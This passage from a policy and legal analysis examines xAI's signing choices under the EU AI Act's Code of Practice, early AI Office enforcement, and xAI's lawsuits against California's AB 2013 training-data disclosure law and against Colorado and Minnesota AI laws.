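xAI signed the safety chapter, which is the longest of the three and demands the most work from a frontier developer. The chapter's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the Act's systemic-risk rules, so most of the full signatories took on few obligations by accepting it, while xAI took on detailed commitments. The chapter also resembles what Musk asked for in 2023, since it lets independent evaluators examine models and publish their concerns. Someone who feared an AI catastrophe and saw copyright as a separate question could reasonably have made the same choice.

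But xAI also had practical reasons to sign. Article 55 already bound it, so signing made supervision easier and added fairly few duties. The AI Office had also promised to be patient with signatories that needed time to implement the Code. xAI may not have prepared seriously for the work, however. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could hardly have carried out the process that the chapter describes.

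The copyright chapter posed a different problem, because a company can hire more safety staff but cannot easily replace training data it has agreed not to collect. xAI's stated principle and its commercial interest both favoured refusing to sign this chapter, and the company's two-sentence statement does not show which mattered more.

xAI's refusal to sign the transparency chapter is the hardest part of its position to defend on principle. That chapter mainly asks companies to complete a documentation form for regulators and business customers, so it does not raise the same trade-secret problem as publishing details of training data. xAI had also agreed to describe its architecture, training method and data to the AI Office when it signed the safety chapter. It has never said what further burden the transparency chapter would impose. The simplest explanation is that xAI wanted to make as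 few commitments as it could outside safety.

### Enforcement and xAI's record in late 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*), but the delay does not cover xAI's duties under Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office's limited staff may help xAI more. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas the safety chapter's drafters had called for 100.

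The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security and risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright because they had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal inquiries. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether xAI was among them. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

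xAI has now published the training-data summary, but it was probably late. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that xAI, OpenAI and Google had all failed to produce one. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027, but xAI released newer ones, such as Grok 4.1, well before its first summary appeared in July 2026. The summary is also thin. The form asks for the most relevant domain names that the company crawled, and xAI's August version names only X.

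The AI Office has announced no finding for or against xAI under the AI Act. The Commission's best-known case about Grok falls under another law, the Digital Services Act, and concerns sexualised images, including some of children, that X users made with the chatbot. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026 that this investigation was still open.

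## Compelled disclosure: xAI's case against AB 2013

xAI eventually published the training-data summary that the EU requires, but it has asked American courts to free it from a similar duty in California. It sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. xAI then sought a preliminary injunction, for which it had to show that it would probably win on at least one of three constitutional claims. Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court, ruled on 4 March 2026 that it had not done so. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case in November.

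### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before they offer Californians a new or substantially updated generative AI system, even for free. The requirement also covers systems released since 1 January 2022. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the topics from Bernal's order.

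Four topics cover the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets further the system's purpose, the number of data points, and their types. Two concern intellectual property: whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Two concern privacy: whether the datasets include personal information or aggregate consumer information. The other four cover how the developer cleaned or modified the data, when it collected the data, when it first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

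Many of the answers can be short, because the law accepts general ranges for the number of data points and half of the topics begin with "whether". The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing may therefore learn only where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it.

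The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or solely to operate aircraft, and defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies. It sets no penalty of its own. An Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful business practices, and the state's Justice Department has requested money for that work. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement. Developers therefore had little basis for judging how much detail the state would demand, and much of xAI's case depends on that level of detail.

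### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that information about its datasets is a trade secret and therefore property. It argued that AB 2013 would destroy this property by forcing xAI to publish it, and that California offers nothing in return.

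The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others do not know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. xAI has decent evidence that it takes such steps, since its employees sign confidentiality terms and can access only the datasets they need, for a limited time.

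xAI's evidence of value is more general. It claims secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them. Its example is legal data, which most developers might take from court websites but a few might also take from less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia. A rival that learned of the extra source could collect the same material. The example is hypothetical, and xAI does not say that it uses Justia. California's lawyers replied that xAI had not identified one specific trade secret it would have to publish, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal faulting the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Naming a secret in a public filing would give it away, but xAI presumably could have asked to show Bernal something more concrete in confidence, since its own motion cites the protective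 orders that courts use to keep training data confidential during lawsuits.

xAI offers two routes from disclosure to a taking. Under *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the government takes property outright when it appropriates the owner's right to exclude others, and a trade secret is worth little once the owner loses that right. The alternative is the *Penn Central* test, under which a court weighs the economic impact of a law, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. xAI says that it began investing in early 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and that the law helps competitors more than the public.

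The argument from expectations works better for old models than for new ones. Sokhansanj thinks the law's reach back to 2022 could strengthen xAI's claim. But xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after California had enacted the law, so it could hardly have been surprised that the duty applied to them. The Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* also hurts xAI. The court rejected drug companies' takings challenge to an Oregon law that made them disclose and explain their prices, because companies in a highly regulated industry could not reasonably expect such information to stay confidential. AI is much less regulated than medicine, though, so *Stolfi* doesn't fully settle xAI's claim. Three weeks after losing before Bernal, xAI urged the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

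xAI is right that AB 2013 offers no compensation. That matters only if complying would really cost the company a secret.

### What the developers have already published

xAI's December 2025 safety framework has a short passage on AB 2013 that lists broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI told the court that it had posted this "high-level, limited disclosure" as a precaution and that the passage does not reveal its trade secrets.

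This concession complicates the trade-secret claim. If the passage satisfies AB 2013, xAI can comply without losing anything. Otherwise, the claim depends on what more California would demand, and xAI cited only a "material risk" that the state would find the passage insufficient. The state's lawyers have since told the Ninth Circuit that the law calls for high-level descriptions, which would make it awkward for the attorney general to insist on fine detail later.

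Sokhansanj found both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures high-level and general, OpenAI's particularly so. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. If California accepts these disclosures, xAI will probably have to show why its own summary would reveal more than theirs.

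xAI's conduct in Europe also weakens its claim about size. Its motion lists the amount of data it uses among its secrets, but its EU summary already places Grok 4.5's text data in a broad size band. A band that wide is of almost no use to a competitor, and AB 2013 accepts ranges too.

xAI's claim is strongest on data sources. If California required xAI to name every company that licensed data to it, rivals could approach the same suppliers. In its reply brief of September 2026, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors about what to collect. This could well be true of some sources, but the claim looks premature because the state has not yet asked for them in court.

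### Three tests for compelled speech

xAI's free-speech claim could affect many more laws. The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, and the Supreme Court has applied it to facts as well as opinions, and to businesses as well as people. How much protection xAI gets depends on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, define them as follows.

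| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson* | When a law regulates commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Some laws survive |
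| *Zauderer* | When a law compels purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

If California proves only that the summaries help some customers compare AI systems, that would probably be enough under *Zauderer*. Under *Central Hudson*, xAI could argue that a narrower disclosure requirement might achieve as much. California would almost certainly lose under strict scrutiny, which requires a much more important interest and a law much more closely tailored to it.

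xAI argues for strict scrutiny on two grounds. It says that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech by making it publish facts it would rather withhold. It also says that the law discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts favoured uses such as aviation and because a Senate analysis of the bill mentioned "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". In xAI's account, California is trying to influence what Grok says by exposing what Grok learned from. Bernal found that the phrase about bias came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and that nothing in the law's text suggested a plan to steer the outputs of models. Sokhansanj thought the argument from the exemptions weak as well, since an exemption for aircraft systems doesn't obviously favour anyone's opinion.

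The argument from content has better support, mainly from a case that another of Musk's companies won. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social network X challenged a California law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation. The district court upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked it. The judges suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing policies, but this law also made companies address what the court called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", such as hate speech and misinformation.

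By contrast, Bernal treated AB 2013's disclosures as commercial speech because they inform people about a product they might use, even though they do not propose a sale. He saw nothing political in a consumer's wish to know whether a model had been trained on certain medical data. He regarded avoiding models that seem biased as one of many reasons people might use the summaries to compare products. The distinction seems sound, because a company can state when it collected its data without taking a position on hate speech or any other issue.

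Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He said he might be inclined to find that the disclosures met the *Zauderer* standard, but the Supreme Court had seldom used that test outside misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson*. xAI had argued that consumers care about how well a model performs, which it already reports in its model cards, and that only competitors could use details of the datasets. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he allowed that later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law was broader than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning this claim, but not the likelihood required for an injunction.

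California's answers to the two claims are in tension, because a more general summary reveals fewer secrets but is less useful to someone choosing a chatbot. Most customers would learn very little from OpenAI's four broad groups. The state needs a summary detailed enough to be useful but not so detailed that it exposes a valuable source, and it has not said how much detail that is.

### The vagueness claim

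A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it requires, or if officials can enforce it however they like. Courts apply this rule more strictly when a law affects speech. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that a "high-level summary" could be 100 words or 100 pages. It also objected that the twelve topics are not exhaustive. Finally, it objected that the law refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which xAI says covers much more material.

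Bernal answered that a precise list follows the phrase "high-level summary" and that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. Ninth Circuit precedent allows laws that list no criteria, so he thought an open-ended list was probably clear enough. He took the question about "training" and "development" more seriously and said he needed more evidence to resolve it. He refused to consider whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, because xAI had not said it had any.

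The vagueness claim is also in tension with the trade-secret claim. xAI must establish that AB 2013 requires valuable detail in order to show a taking, but it also says that nobody can tell how much detail the law requires. Lawyers may plead alternatives, and uncertainty can itself push a cautious company to reveal too much, as xAI argued. But the uncertainty makes it harder to prove that the law will take anything in particular.

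### The appeal

xAI's opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, filed in May 2026 as case No. 26-1591, called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta replied in July that information to help consumers choose between AI models is "classic commercial speech", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

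Several groups filed friend-of-the-court briefs on California's side. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The group argued that if only speech that proposes a sale were commercial, courts would struggle to fit any compulsory product information into that category. The label comparison works for most of the twelve topics but is weaker for the "sources or owners" of datasets, because a food label lists ingredients but usually not their suppliers.

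In another brief, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a group of AI researchers argued that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination occurs when a model trains on the questions later used to test it, which inflates its scores. This weakens xAI's claim that consumers need only performance results. A high-level summary might not expose contamination, but the problem shows why buyers cannot always rely on scores alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for stronger speech rights, also supported the state. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute says that laws requiring accurate information about commercial products should face only a relaxed test.

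xAI's best reply is that California's reasoning has no obvious limit. In its Supreme Court brief on the Oregon law, xAI pointed out that consumers would also like to know how Rolex sets its prices and chooses its customers. If any information about a product counts as commercial speech, and satisfying consumers' interest in it counts as a substantial aim, a state could demand almost anything. Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California on this point on 18 November 2026, when she asked its lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The state could answer that *Central Hudson* supplies a limit, since a law must go no further than necessary, but that answer is less useful to a state that would prefer *Zauderer*.

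The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The judges are considering only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a win for California would not end the lawsuit. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court until they rule, and AB 2013 remains in force.

### How a ruling could reach SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The test the Ninth Circuit chooses could affect other transparency laws. If the court held that a disclosure is commercial only when it proposes a sale, the safety documents required by SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, would probably face strict scrutiny too. Transformer notes that even the intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits that could delay such laws.

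SB 53 may be more exposed on free speech than AB 2013. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another California law, which required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. The Ninth Circuit blocked it under strict scrutiny, objecting that it made businesses give opinions about harm. A developer assessing the chance of a catastrophe under SB 53 also has to make a judgement, whereas a developer stating under AB 2013 whether it licensed its data only reports a fact. SB 53 is safer on trade secrets because it allows redactions, which AB 2013 does not.

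A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California but not in New York, where judges could choose whether to follow its reasoning. A victory for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws much less. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that joined the brief against xAI, told Transformer that the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low", but that a loss for California could prevent lawmakers from using public transparency as a tool.

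### The Colorado and Minnesota suits

xAI's other lawsuits of 2026 concern different kinds of duty. On 9 April it challenged Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. That law targets algorithmic discrimination, such as an AI system that unfairly rejects job applicants from a particular group.

Minnesota's law bans AI "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1, and it was due to take effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July and asked two days later for an emergency order to halt enforcement. The court refused that request and later refused a preliminary injunction (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge gave xAI's delay as one reason, saying that a company that truly feared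 irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly to file this action".

xAI waited even longer in California, where it sued fifteen months after the governor signed AB 2013 and sought an injunction only once the law was in force. Bernal decided against it on the merits, but a court that followed the Minnesota judge could also hold that delay against xAI.
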